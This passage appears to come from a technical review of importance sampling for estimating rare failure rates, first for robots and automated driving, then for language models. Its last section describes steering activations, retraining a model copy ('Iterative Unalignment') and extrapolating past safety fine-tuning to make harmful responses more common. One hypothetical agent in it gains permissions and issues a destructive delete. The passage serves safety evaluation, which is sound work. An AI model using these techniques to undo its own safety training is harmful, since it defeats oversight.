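| Square-root rule, perfect predictor | 24% | 42 | practically zero | 0.02 times p |

The mixture helps the proportional rule most. Without the mixture, a failure from region B occurs once in a million runs and then raises the estimate to 500 times the true rate. With it, such a failure occurs about once in 20,000 runs and raises the estimate to 10 times the true rate. The square-root rule gains much less, because its largest weight in this example is only 1.99 even without the mixture.

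No mixture of random runs and runs guided by this predictor finds region B faster than random testing, because each guided run is less likely than a random run to start there. The half-random mixture also reduces the expected number of region A failures from five to 2.6 per 1,000 runs, which makes the estimate of that region's contribution less precise.

The parallel random test that Uesato and colleagues recommend works in much the same way, but a mixture uses its runs more efficiently. Every run contributes to a single weighted estimate, so the tester doesn't have to choose between two estimates afterwards.

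### An upper limit with a guarantee

If the weights have a known limit, a tester can calculate an upper bound on p that holds regardless of what the predictor has missed. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derive such a bound in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They start from a set of initial conditions that a simplified model of a machine classifies as safe, and want to bound how often the machine fails from this set in a more accurate simulation.

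The usual confidence limits for counts of failures don't apply to weighted outcomes, which can take values other than 0 and 1. Dietrich and colleagues instead use an empirical Bernstein bound, an inequality for averages of numbers between 0 and 1 that becomes tighter when the observed variance is small. They divide the weighted outcomes by the largest possible weight, W, so that they fit this range, apply the inequality and multiply the result by W again. With probability at least 1 − β, the failure rate then satisfies

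$$p \;\le\; \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where V̂ is the observed variance of a single weighted outcome. (The theorem as printed extends the square root over the last term as well, but the proof arrives at the form shown here.)

The last term accounts for failures that the tester hasn't seen. It doesn't depend on the observed outcomes, so it remains even when the variance is misleadingly small. In the example, suppose 1,000 runs from a half-random mixture with W = 2 include no failure from region B. The estimate is about 0.0001, but the 95% confidence bound is about 0.0175, which is valid but almost 90 times the true rate.

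Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on two simulated systems. In one, a car has to brake behind another without hitting it. The set of supposedly safe starts was based on the car braking at 8 metres per second squared, but in the accurate simulation it could brake at only 3. A Gaussian process learned that the collisions were in a small area at the edge of the set, and the tester drew the guided runs from there. The true failure rate, measured with 100 million random runs, was 0.00845.

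The weighted bound's distance from the true rate shrank almost in proportion to 1/n, compared with about 1/√n for the standard limit from random testing. The formula predicts this when the variance is small enough for the last term to dominate. The advantage can't continue indefinitely, because a defensive mixture always includes some harmless starts, which keep the variance above zero. In a long enough test, the square-root term therefore dominates.

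The other system was a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers, whose state has 12 dimensions. It had to stay above 0.92 metres after the first second and below 1.5 metres for the whole five-second flight. The learned region missed some failures, and Dietrich and colleagues drew only 15% of runs from it. After a million runs, with an allowed error probability of one in a million, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the random bound was 0.0143, compared with a true rate of about 0.0137.

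The improvement is real but small, and 0.0138 looks slightly too low. With 85% random runs, even a guided distribution that produced only failures would typically put the bound about 0.0002 above the true rate. Rounding and a slightly low estimate could explain the difference.

Neither system fails rarely. Both failure rates are close to one in 100, so many failures occur in both guided and random testing. For a very reliable agent, the last term decides how low a rate the tester can certify. If no run fails, the estimate and the observed variance are both zero, and the bound is

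$$\frac{7\times 2\times\ln 40}{3(n-1)} \approx \frac{17.2}{n}$$

for W = 2 and 95% confidence. Certifying a rate of one in 100,000 therefore takes about 1.7 million runs without a failure. A random test needs only 300,000. Part of the difference comes from the inequality itself, which would require about 860,000 runs even if all the weights were 1. The rest comes from allowing weights of up to 2.

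### The limit on guarantees without assumptions

A better inequality could reduce the 1.7 million, but not below the 300,000 needed for random testing. The following argument for this limit doesn't come from any of the papers discussed here.

Suppose a tester wants to show that an agent's failure rate is below ε. The tester can divide all possible starts into 1/ε sets, each with probability ε under P. The proposal's probabilities for these sets add up to 1, so they can't all be greater than ε. At least one set, S, is therefore no more likely under the proposal than in ordinary operation.

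Now compare two agents. One never fails. The other fails from every start in S and from no other start, so its failure rate is exactly ε. The chance that n independent guided runs all miss S is

$$(1-q(S))^n \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)^n \;\approx\; e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

If they do, the faulty agent passes every run, just as the safe one would. A tester who would certify the safe agent after these results must also certify the faulty one. Keeping the chance of this mistake below 5% takes about 3/ε runs, the same number as in random testing. The importance weights don't help, because there are no failures to weight.

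A tester who visited each of the 1/ε sets once, instead of drawing starts independently, would catch this faulty agent with a third as many runs. But an agent's failures may not follow the tester's division into sets. Suppose that each start in a very large pool independently has probability ε of being one from which the agent always fails. However the tester chooses, each new start fails with probability ε regardless of earlier results, so the chance that n different starts are all safe is again (1 − ε)ⁿ.

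Real failures are rarely scattered like this. A pose close to a dangerous one is usually dangerous too, and a learned predictor relies on such similarities. So a tester can use guided testing to certify a low failure rate with fewer runs only by assuming something about where the failures are. For the humanoid, the tester assumes that the finished agent falls in similar ways to its weaker versions. If that is wrong, a short test can give too low an estimate even with the weights applied.

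Proving that an agent is unreliable is easier. The weighted estimate is never negative and its average is the true failure rate, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of tests. A tester can therefore divide the estimate by 20 and claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least that high. This holds for any proposal that meets the support condition and for any predictor, however bad. In the example, a typical guided estimate of 0.0001 from only 1,000 runs would support the weak claim that the agent fails at least once per 200,000 episodes on average.

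Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the failure probability, using the strong assumption that failures are orthogonally monotone. This means that if the system fails under some conditions, it also fails under any that are at least as extreme in every respect. Every safe run therefore proves that all milder conditions are safe too. From a first batch of runs, they train a classifier whose predicted failure region is certain to include every real failure. They then estimate the probability of this larger region by importance sampling, which needs no further runs of the tested system. To avoid missing part of the region, they centre the proposal distribution on several points, each the most likely failure in its own part. If the classifier is poor, the region is too large and the method overestimates the failure probability, which is safer than underestimating it.

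When the assumption holds, the tester may need far fewer runs. Suppose that only a car's initial speed varies, that going faster never makes a crash less likely, and that chance plays no part in the outcome. If only one start in 100,000 is faster than a certain speed, a single safe run at that speed proves that the car crashes in at most one in 100,000 episodes. When more conditions vary, the tester needs many safe runs to trace the edge of the failure region. The method can't be used for the humanoid, because its poses have no natural order from mild to extreme, and the same pose can end in a fall on one attempt and not on the next.

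## Biases introduced by the way an evaluation is run

A guided estimate that usually comes out too low can still be right on average over many tests. Several common shortcuts make the average itself wrong, some too low and others too high, so repeating the test and averaging the results doesn't correct the error. Most have a simple remedy if the tester applies it before the first run.

### Starts that the test never reaches

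Rejection sampling can discard hundreds of draws for every start it keeps, so a tester may decide to skip all starts whose predicted risk is below some cut-off. This breaks the support condition. If S is the set of skipped starts, the average estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = p - \int_S P(x)\,f^*(x)\,dx,$$

which is never above p. The loss depends on the true risk of the skipped starts, not on their predicted risk. In the two-region example with an exact predictor, skipping the ordinary starts lowers the average by 1%. In the example with regions A and B, the predictor rates region B as harmless, and the same cut-off removes half of p. The results look alike in both cases, because a skipped start produces no data.

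A tester can fix this by giving every start some chance of selection. He and colleagues use a risk cut-off of 0.3 to choose terrain for their four-legged robot, but still meet the support condition. If no possible bump scores above 0.3, they draw one at random. Otherwise, they make 1% of their choices at random. Alternatively, a tester can run a separate random test on the skipped set, multiply the failure rate from that test by the set's probability, and add the result to the guided estimate.

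A similar loss can occur when the tester draws from a fixed pool without repeating any start. Suppose the proposal gives one start a 2% chance in each of 100 draws. The weight P/q is correct only if this start appears twice on average. If it can appear only once, its failures count for at most half as much as they should. He et al. note that such a test needs weights based on each start's chance of entering the sample at all.

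### Clipped and self-normalised weights

A single failure with a large weight can dominate an estimate. One response is clipping, which replaces every weight above a limit L with L. The average estimate then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\min(w,L)\,c] = p - \int_{w>L} P(x)\,f^*(x)\left(1-\frac{L}{w(x)}\right)dx,$$

so clipping can only lower it. Under the square-root rule, a failure from region B has a weight of 1.99. Clipping at 1 halves that region's contribution, which puts the average estimate 25% below p. It does reduce the largest errors, since a test of 1,000 runs with one failure from region B now gives about 0.0011 instead of 0.0021. But 95% of such tests contain no failure from region B, and clipping leaves their estimates as low as before.

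A defensive mixture limits the weights without this bias because it changes which starts the tester draws. He et al. also change the sampling in their tests of a simulated robot arm under outside forces. Once an episode's accumulated weight falls below 0.01, they draw the remaining forces at random and keep the accumulated weight. The estimate stays unbiased because the recorded weights still match how the forces were drawn.

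Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs:

$$\hat p_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This is convenient when the tester knows P or q only up to a constant, because the constant cancels. The result also can't exceed 1. However, the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages, and for large n the bias is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(p\,\mathbb{E}_q[w^2] - \mathbb{E}_q[w^2c]\right).$$

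With a good proposal, failures have small weights, so the second term is small and the estimate is too high on average. In the earlier humanoid example, steady poses make up only 1% of the episodes but have a weight of 99, compared with 1/99 for unsteady ones. With 1,000 episodes, the overestimate is about 10% by the formula and 13% by an exact calculation. With 100 episodes, 37% of evaluations contain no steady pose. All the weights are then equal and cancel, so the estimate is the raw share of falls, which averages 100 times p. Across all evaluations of this size, the average estimate is about 37 times p.

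He and colleagues avoid this bias by using unnormalised weights to estimate failure rates. They normalise weights only when resampling training data, where they accept a small error. If q has an unknown constant, the tester can estimate it from separate draws, as in the rejection-sampling procedure described earlier.

Moss and colleagues use self-normalised weights for systems whose outcomes are partly random. These weights can bias the estimate because the third rule for choosing tests draws only from the region where the model predicts failures. Suppose this region contains nearly all failures but seldom occurs in ordinary operation, and the tester calculates each weight from the rule that drew the case. On average, each of the three rules then adds about p, the failure probability, to the numerator, but the first two each add 1 to the denominator and the third adds almost nothing. With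 many tests, the estimate approaches 1.5 times p. The tester can prevent this by using the average density of all three rules in every weight.

### Fitting and estimating on the same runs

Many methods run tests in batches and refit the predictor after each one. This doesn't by itself cause bias. If the proposal for each batch depends only on earlier batches, and every run keeps the weight it had when the tester drew it, each batch's estimate equals p on average. Bias appears when the tester recalculates the weights of old runs using a proposal that depends on those runs' outcomes.

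Suppose the starts fall into two equally common and equally dangerous halves, and the tester runs two batches of the same size. The first batch is random. If it contains a failure, the second batch draws 90% of its starts from the half where that failure occurred. The tester then pools the batches and calculates all the weights from the average of the two proposals. That average draws 70% of starts from the oversampled half, so each run from that half has a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. This weight would be correct if the tester had fixed both proposals in advance. But the tester chose the second proposal to oversample the half where the first batch failed, so the failure in the first batch always counts as 0.71 failures instead of one. If the first batch seldom contains a failure, the average estimate is 14% too low.

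A less obvious error comes from giving more weight to the batches that appear more precise. Suppose two batches of equal size each have λ expected failures, all of equal weight. The estimated variance of a batch is nearly proportional to its number of failures, N₁ or N₂. Weighting by the inverse of this variance gives the harmonic mean of the two counts, whose average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2N_1N_2}{N_1+N_2}\right] = \lambda - \frac12 + \frac{e^{-2\lambda}}{2}.$$

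The ratio counts as zero if neither batch has a failure. The estimate is too low by about half a failure on average, or 10% when λ is 5, because a batch that has few failures by luck looks precise and gets too much weight. Weighting the batches by their sizes avoids this bias.

It is safest to fit everything first and then test on new runs. For the physical robot arm, He and colleagues fixed the predictor, the policies and the rule for switching between policies before analysing 50 test scenes that they hadn't used to set the switching threshold. Their confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty from choosing that threshold or fitting the predictor.

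### Choosing the estimate after seeing the results

The safeguard that Uesato and colleagues recommend, reporting the parallel random test's estimate if it finds "several" failures, makes the reported rate too high on average. The tester uses the random result only when it contains many failures. Let N be the number of failures in the random test, λ its expected value and k the threshold. If N is a Poisson variable, the part of its average that comes from values of at least k is λP(N ≥ k − 1). The guided estimate has an average of p and is independent of N, so

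$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{reported rate}]}{p} = P(N\ge k-1)+P(N<k)$$

$$= 1+P(N=k-1).$$

The overestimate thus equals the chance of falling exactly one failure short of the threshold. With a threshold of three, it is 18% when one failure is expected, peaks at 27% when two are expected, and is below 1% when 0.1 or 10 are expected. Individual tests can have larger errors. When one failure is expected, 8% of tests reach the threshold, and their estimates average 3.3 times the true rate.

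A tester can avoid the bias by combining the guided estimate p̂_g and the random estimate p̂_r with a share β that is fixed in advance:

$$\hat p = \beta\,\hat p_g + (1-\beta)\,\hat p_r.$$

The combined estimate averages p for any fixed β, the weight on the guided estimate. Its variance is smallest when each estimate is weighted in inverse proportion to its true variance, but β doesn't have to be exact. If the guided estimate has a variance 34 times smaller than the random one, the best β is 0.97, but β = 0.9 still makes the combined variance about 30 times smaller than that of the random test alone. The tester can base β on earlier tests, but not on the results being combined. Another unbiased option is to pool the two sets of runs as a defensive mixture.

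The rule for stopping a test can also bias the estimate. Suppose a tester runs random episodes until the first failure, on episode N, and reports 1/N. The average of 1/N is p·ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which for the humanoid is nearly 12 times p. Fixing the number of episodes beforehand removes this bias. A tester who prefers to stop at the k-th failure, with k at least 2, can report (k − 1)/(N − 1), where N is now the episode of the k-th failure. This estimate is unbiased. Stopping a guided test as soon as the confidence interval looks narrow enough tends to give too low an estimate, since the interval is often narrow because no failure with a large weight has occurred yet.

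### Choosing the agent

A developer who tests several agents and reports the lowest failure rate makes a similar mistake. Suppose ten agents are equally reliable, and each test has three expected failures of equal weight. The average number of failures for the best-looking agent is

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(N_1,\dots,N_{10})] = \sum_{j\ge1}P(N\ge j)^{10} \approx 0.71,$$

or about a quarter of the true value of three. In 40% of such comparisons, at least one agent has no failures at all. With 30 expected failures per agent, the lowest estimate still averages only about 73% of the true rate.

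He and colleagues warn that the lowest failure rates over their training rounds may be too optimistic for this reason. For the four-legged robot, the lowest of three rates after retraining on random data is 6% below their average. For the simulated arm, the failure rate was 2.07% in the best round of guided retraining and 2.08% in the last. Each of these two rates comes from 50,000 episodes with about 1,000 failures, so chance has little effect on them.

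The remedy is to test the chosen agent again on new runs and report only that result. With guided testing, though, a second test with the same predictor may not be enough. Suppose two agents both fail in 0.02% of episodes, one only from region A and the other only from region B. In a test of 1,000 runs that rarely samples region B, the agent that fails from region B has a 90% chance of showing no failures, so the developer will probably choose it. A second test with the same predictor would probably show no failures either. The second test should include random runs or use a predictor fitted to different data.

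### Retraining after a test

Uesato and colleagues suggest training the agent on the failures found in a test to make it more robust. After retraining, sampling with the old predictor still favours the starts that used to be dangerous. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the support condition holds, but most of the test runs may now go to faults that have already been repaired.

In the example, suppose retraining removes every failure from region A and changes nothing in region B. The true failure rate falls from 0.0002 to 0.0001. A typical test of 1,000 guided runs gave an estimate of 0.0001 before retraining and gives zero afterwards, so all the failures appear to be gone when half of them remain. The guided test now finds failures only half as fast as random testing, and half of its runs go to region A.

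After the agent is retrained, the tester should refit the predictor to the new agent's runs and keep a share of runs random to catch new faults. Starts used for retraining shouldn't appear in the next test, because the agent may have learned to handle those cases without becoming more reliable elsewhere. If the pool of starts is small and fixed, the tester should set some aside before retraining.

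### Errors in the reference distribution and the failure definition

As with the traffic models, importance weights can't correct a difference between P and real operation, so the estimated failure rate can be too high or too low. Moss and colleagues assume that aircraft approach the runway at an average angle of 3°, with a standard deviation of 0.5°. Suppose their runway detector failed only at angles above 4.5°. Their model would put 0.13% of approaches in that range. If the true standard deviation were 0.6°, the figure would be 0.62%, nearly five times as high. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends largely on the distribution they chose, and they recommend learning it from flight data.

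A tester who later obtains a better distribution P′ doesn't have to repeat the runs. They can weight each recorded run by P′(x)/q(x) instead and take the same average to estimate the failure rate under P′. This works only if q gives some probability to every dangerous start that is possible under P′. If P′ makes some rarely tested starts common, their weights will be large and the new estimate will be imprecise.

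The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. For the four-legged robot, He and colleagues count falls, hard contacts of the body or thighs, getting stuck, and failing to reach the end of the terrain in time. The time limit was 40 steps in training but 30 in evaluation, so a robot that took 35 steps to reach the end would succeed in training but fail in evaluation. A developer interested only in falls would need a separate estimate, which is possible if the report gives failures by type.

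### Differences between simulated and real failures

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. A simulator can exaggerate or hide danger, so the bias has no fixed direction. The review also finds that researchers use partly overlapping or inconsistent terms for this gap, which makes their results harder to compare.

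*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports hundreds of matched tests in which a small physical car and a simulated copy of it had to stay in lane and avoid obstacles on indoor tracks. The tests compared pure simulation, a real car with simulated sensor data, a real car with virtual objects added to its real sensor data, and fully real driving. Runs varied less in pure simulation than in reality, and some failures occurred in one type of test but not in another. Differences in what the car perceived mattered more than differences in how it moved, and only the tests with virtual objects in real sensor data reproduced the real failures. These results suggest that pure simulation may give too low a failure rate, but a few hundred tests can't measure the gap for rare failures.

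Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, propose a correction for robot arms that handle objects. They simulate a large number of situations and repeat a random selection of n on the real robot. If Yᵢ is the real score and Ỹᵢ the simulated one, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-\tilde Y_i) + \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}\tilde Y_i,$$

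where N is the number of situations tested only in simulation. The second term is the simulated average, and the first corrects its bias. The method needed 20–25% fewer real trials than real testing alone to give similar confidence limits. By the usual large-sample formula, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the real and simulated scores for the same situation, if both vary equally and simulation is unlimited.

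The scores run from 0 to 1 and can include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so they are not always failure rates. If they are failure rates, an error of 0.01 in the simulated average matters little for a robot that fails often, but it would be about 1,100 times the humanoid's failure rate.

The correction becomes uninformative when failures are rare. If 300 paired trials contain no failure in either setting, the first term is zero and the estimate equals the simulator's figure, although the real rate could be as high as 1%. A tester could choose risky situations for the real trials and weight the differences by P/q, but this helps only if the simulator or predictor correctly predicts where real failures occur. Badithela and colleagues cite evidence that simulators often rank policies in the same order as real tests, so a simulator may still help testers choose between agents even when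 its failure rates are wrong.

### What a reader needs to check an estimate

A reader can't detect most of these errors from a failure rate and a confidence interval alone. The table lists what else a test report should contain.

| Information | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| P, the failure definition and the simulator used | Judge whether the test matches real operation |
| q, with its density for every run | Check the support condition, recalculate the weights or apply a different P |
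| Smallest and largest weights, including those of safe runs | Calculate how much one further failure could change the estimate |
| Runs and failures in each region | See whether a region without failures had enough runs |
| Data used to fit the predictor and choose the agent, estimator and stopping point | Check that the final test used new runs and rules fixed in advance |
| Parallel random runs and their failures, even if there were none | Compare the guided estimate with one that doesn't depend on the predictor |

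Suppose researchers report a failure rate of 0.01% for the agent with regions A and B, based on 1,000 guided runs. They also report that all five failures came from region A and that about 500 runs started elsewhere. The predictor gave all starts outside region A the same score, so these 500 runs are effectively a random sample of those starts. None of them failed, so a reader can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate outside region A is below 0.6%. Another 1,000 parallel random runs without a failure would lower this limit to about 0.2%, which is still twenty times the reported rate.

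## Estimating failure rates of language models

A tester can tilt the sampling of both the prompts a language model receives and the text it generates. The model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw picks the next one. The prompt corresponds to the initial condition x, and the tokens correspond to the disturbances during an episode. For cars, testers had to estimate the ordinary probabilities of disturbances from traffic data, but a language model computes them, so a tester with access to them knows the exact probability of any response.

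The failure rate is still the average of f\*(x) over ordinary prompts, but models that fail in very different ways can have the same average. One model may fail every time on one prompt in 10,000, while another may fail once in 10,000 attempts on every prompt. The tester has to find the rare prompts that make the first model fail. Every prompt is equally likely to produce a failure in the second model, so the tester has to make the rare outputs more common.

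*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test with one response per prompt can miss. The researchers gave five open models 313 harmful requests and used a trained classifier to judge the responses. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew tokens at random and collected 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

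Earlier work concentrated on rare inputs. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave small models random inputs, always took the most probable next token, and estimated how often it was a particular rare one. For such problems, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes multilevel splitting, which works towards the event in stages, as subset simulation does. The method works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It needs no importance weights, but it samples from a fitted approximation of the activations, which can bias the estimate. Which method performs best depends on how the researchers count computation.

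### Learning which problems cause errors

Kim and colleagues tilt the distribution of inputs. Their inputs are school arithmetic problems made from nine templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template has about 100,000 versions, and all versions are equally likely under P. As described earlier, the model fails on a problem when the majority vote over K of its answers is wrong.

Most of a model's errors on a template often occurred with a single value in one blank. On a template about making coffee with a given ratio of sugar to water, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 86% of its errors when the water term was 1, because it then converted cups to teaspoons unnecessarily. On a template about juggling, gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its errors when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. On a template about fruit, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 81% of its errors when an area was 35, and it repeatedly miscalculated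 35 × 43.

Some errors were spread more evenly. Kim and colleagues measured how unevenly the errors for each blank were spread, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1. The blank with the most uneven errors scored between 0.21 and 0.98, depending on the model and template.

They then learned a proposal Q with the cross-entropy method:

1. Start with a Q that draws every value for every blank with equal probability.
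2. Draw N problems from Q, run the model on them and keep the failures. If there are none, repeat this step with the same Q.
3. For each value, add up the importance weights P/Q of the failures that contain it. Divide by the total weight of all failures.
4. Move each probability in Q a tenth of the way towards the share from step 3, and return to step 2.
5. After ten rounds, mix Q with P so that 10%, 30% or 50% of the test problems come from P. Estimate the failure rate with importance weights.

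The weights in step 3 correct for the values that Q already favours. If the shares stayed the same in every round, Q would move 65% of the way towards them. A value that normally appears in 1% of problems but in 86% of failures would then appear in about 56% of the draws from Q.

Q fills each blank independently, which wastes some tests. If a model fails on 35 × 43 and 20 × 17, Q makes all four numbers more likely, so it also produces combinations the model gets right, such as 35 × 17.

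Kim and colleagues compared how many problems each method needed for a confidence interval of the same width, including the problems used in the ten learning rounds. The table gives some of their results with 10% of the final problems drawn from P.

| Model and template | Vote over 4 answers | Over 8 | Over 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, template 6 (fruit) | 1.1-fold | 2.8-fold | 156-fold |
| Qwen, template 6 (fruit) | 5.4-fold | 15.8-fold | 17.1-fold |
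| Qwen, template 0 | 3.7-fold | 6.5-fold | 16.4-fold |
| Qwen, template 4 | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |

With larger votes, the remaining failures come from fewer problems, but this doesn't always help, as the results for template 4 show. The 156-fold saving came from one pair of model and template. No other pair exceeded 17-fold, and the median saving at the largest vote size was 4.6-fold.

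Kim and colleagues tested three models on nine templates, but they report savings for only 18 of the 27 pairs. In the other nine, failures were too rare to study. For pairs without any failures, they give an upper limit of about five failures per million. The pairs most likely to reach the "five nines" of the paper's title, one failure in 100,000, are therefore the ones without a measured saving. The method needs some failures from ordinary sampling before it can start. Weaker agents solved this problem for the humanoid. A vote over fewer answers could serve as a weaker agent here, although its errors would be less concentrated.

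The savings may also be hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues include only settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the reference rate in 98 to 100 of 100 repeated tests. Among those, they use the setting with the largest savings for each level of precision. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't choose settings this way.

### Making harmful responses more common

Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and alter the model to make harmful responses more common. They compute the average difference between its activations on safe and unsafe text, then add a multiple of this difference to the model's activations as it generates a response. The response's importance weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

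They limit the weights in two ways. At each token, they can mix the altered model's probabilities with the original ones. After a set number of tokens, they can switch to the original model, so all later tokens have a ratio of 1. With equal mixing and a switch after ten tokens, for example, no weight could exceed 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. They choose the strength of the change, the mixing share and the switching point by using the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests, then apply the same settings to every request.

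The weighted estimates matched those from random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. The comparison is weakest at these low probabilities because the reference estimates came from only 10,000 random responses per request. At a rate of one in 10,000, a sample of that size contains one harmful response on average and none 37% of the time.

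Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, even innocently, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of the failure rate in ordinary use, which depends on how often people choose each wording.

### Retraining a copy of the model

Steering the activations requires examples of the harmful behaviour, and choosing the settings requires some harmful responses. Yang and colleagues want to estimate events that are too rare to provide either. In their method, Iterative Unalignment, the proposal is a copy of the model with changed parameters. In each round, they generate B responses y₁, …, y_B from the current copy and adjust it to increase

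$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[S(y_i)-\lambda R(y_i)\big].$$

S is a substitute score that should rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is the appearance of a certain token, S is the average log-probability that the copy gives this token at each step, so it guides training even when the token never appears. R is a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the copy's next-token probabilities from the original model's, summed over all steps. The program raises λ when the importance weights become too unequal and lowers it when they are more even than necessary. After 300 training rounds of 128 responses each, the tester draws new responses from the finished copy and reweights them.

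S doesn't have to match the event exactly. In Yang and colleagues' example, an agent gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. If S rewarded only the delete command, the copy would produce many harmless attempts without the extra permissions, which only wastes samples. It is more harmful if S leaves out one way of failing, because the copy may then rarely produce that failure and the estimate will usually be too low.

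To check the estimates, Yang and colleagues needed very rare events with known probabilities. Their main test asks whether a given token v appears within L tokens after the prompt "Once upon a time". Its probability is

$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_p\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}p(v\mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf 1\{v\notin y_{<\ell}\}\right],$$

where p is the original model and y with subscript <ℓ is the text before step ℓ. The sum adds the probability of v at each step until v first appears. Every ordinary text therefore gives a positive estimate for v, even if v never appears, and the same text gives an estimate for every other token in the vocabulary. The reference values go down to about one in a billion, and even the rarest have a relative error of only about 1%. This shortcut also makes importance sampling unnecessary for these particular events, which are useful mainly because their probabilities are known.

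The researchers tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion. They counted how many responses each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. This is a looser target than the factor of three used for the humanoid. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small.

| Event | Probability | Saving in responses after training | Saving in computation with training |
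|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 50 (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 84,000-fold | 950-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in this order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |
| The same three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 196-fold | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "people" in this order | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 113-fold | 0.42-fold |
| "the", "was", "and" in this order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 12-fold | 0.017-fold |

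For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average saving in computation was above 800-fold at every reported accuracy level and text length. A saving below 1-fold means that the method took more computation than random testing. The three-token results imply that training took about as much computation as 68,000 random responses. Random testing needs about 3/p responses to reach the factor-of-ten target, where p is the event's probability, so for such short texts the method saves computation only when the event is rarer than about one in 23,000.

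The 800-fold and 10- to 20-fold savings don't show that Yang and colleagues have the better method, because Angell and colleagues studied much more common events, which random testing can estimate with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also count responses rather than total computation, and they use one altered model for hundreds of requests.

### Extrapolating from an amplified model

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from two versions of a model, M before safety training and N after it. They reverse the change that training made:

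$$\log p_\alpha(u)=\log p_M(u)+\alpha\,[\log p_M(u)-\log p_N(u)]-\log Z_\alpha.$$

Here u is a possible next token and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N and setting it to 0 gives M. Positive values go beyond M and should make failures more common. The method has three steps:

1. **Amplify:** generate responses at several positive values of α.
2. **Locate:** without judging any responses, measure how far each amplified model has moved from M. Use this to choose a value α\* at which failures should be common but still increasing steadily.
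3. **Estimate:** judge about 1,000 new responses at α\*. The share of failures gives the failure rate there, and the token probabilities of the failing responses give the slope s of its logarithm.

The estimate at another value β, such as −1 for the safety-trained model, is then

$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P(\alpha^*)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)s}.$$

In one example, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes using a function whose running time reveals nothing about the codes. An ordinary equality test counts as a failure. At α\* = 4.5, there were 124 failures in 1,024 responses, which was enough to estimate the failure rates of both versions. Measuring those rates directly took a few hundred thousand responses.

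Pernice and Aranguri (2026) introduced the idea of extrapolating between two models in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They combined Qwen 3 4B with a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse. The 30-fold reduction in rollouts is for separating prompts that produced at least one harmful response in 100,000 from prompts that produced none. It doesn't measure how accurate the estimated rates are.

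Extrapolation is biased if the logarithm of the failure rate doesn't change linearly. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore check the extrapolated rates by reweighting the same responses with importance sampling. Of 41 extrapolated failure rates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates measured by direct counting, for rates down to a few in 100,000.

For short expressions that could fail in only one way, importance sampling with a tuned proposal was the most accurate, with a typical error of 19% compared with 36% for extrapolation, but it needed about four times as many judged responses. For complete functions, which could fail in several ways, the altered model sometimes produced none of the failing programs that the target model wrote. Reweighting the amplified responses gave an estimate 77 times too low in one such case and 11 times too high in another. Extrapolation was within about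 30% in both cases, though elsewhere it was once eight times too low and once five times too high. A large difference between the two estimates indicates a problem but doesn't show which estimate is wrong.

Some of the agreement may be luck. In one task, the program had to read a file without running code hidden in it, and the failure of interest was using an unsafe loading function. For two of the safety-trained models, all 13 failures in the direct counts used the safe function but mishandled an error message, which the benchmark also counted as a failure. Few such programs appeared among the amplified failures. The extrapolated rate was 14% too low for one model and an eighth of the directly counted rate for the other. If most amplified failures used the unsafe function, the close estimate for the first model came from extrapolating the rate of a different failure.

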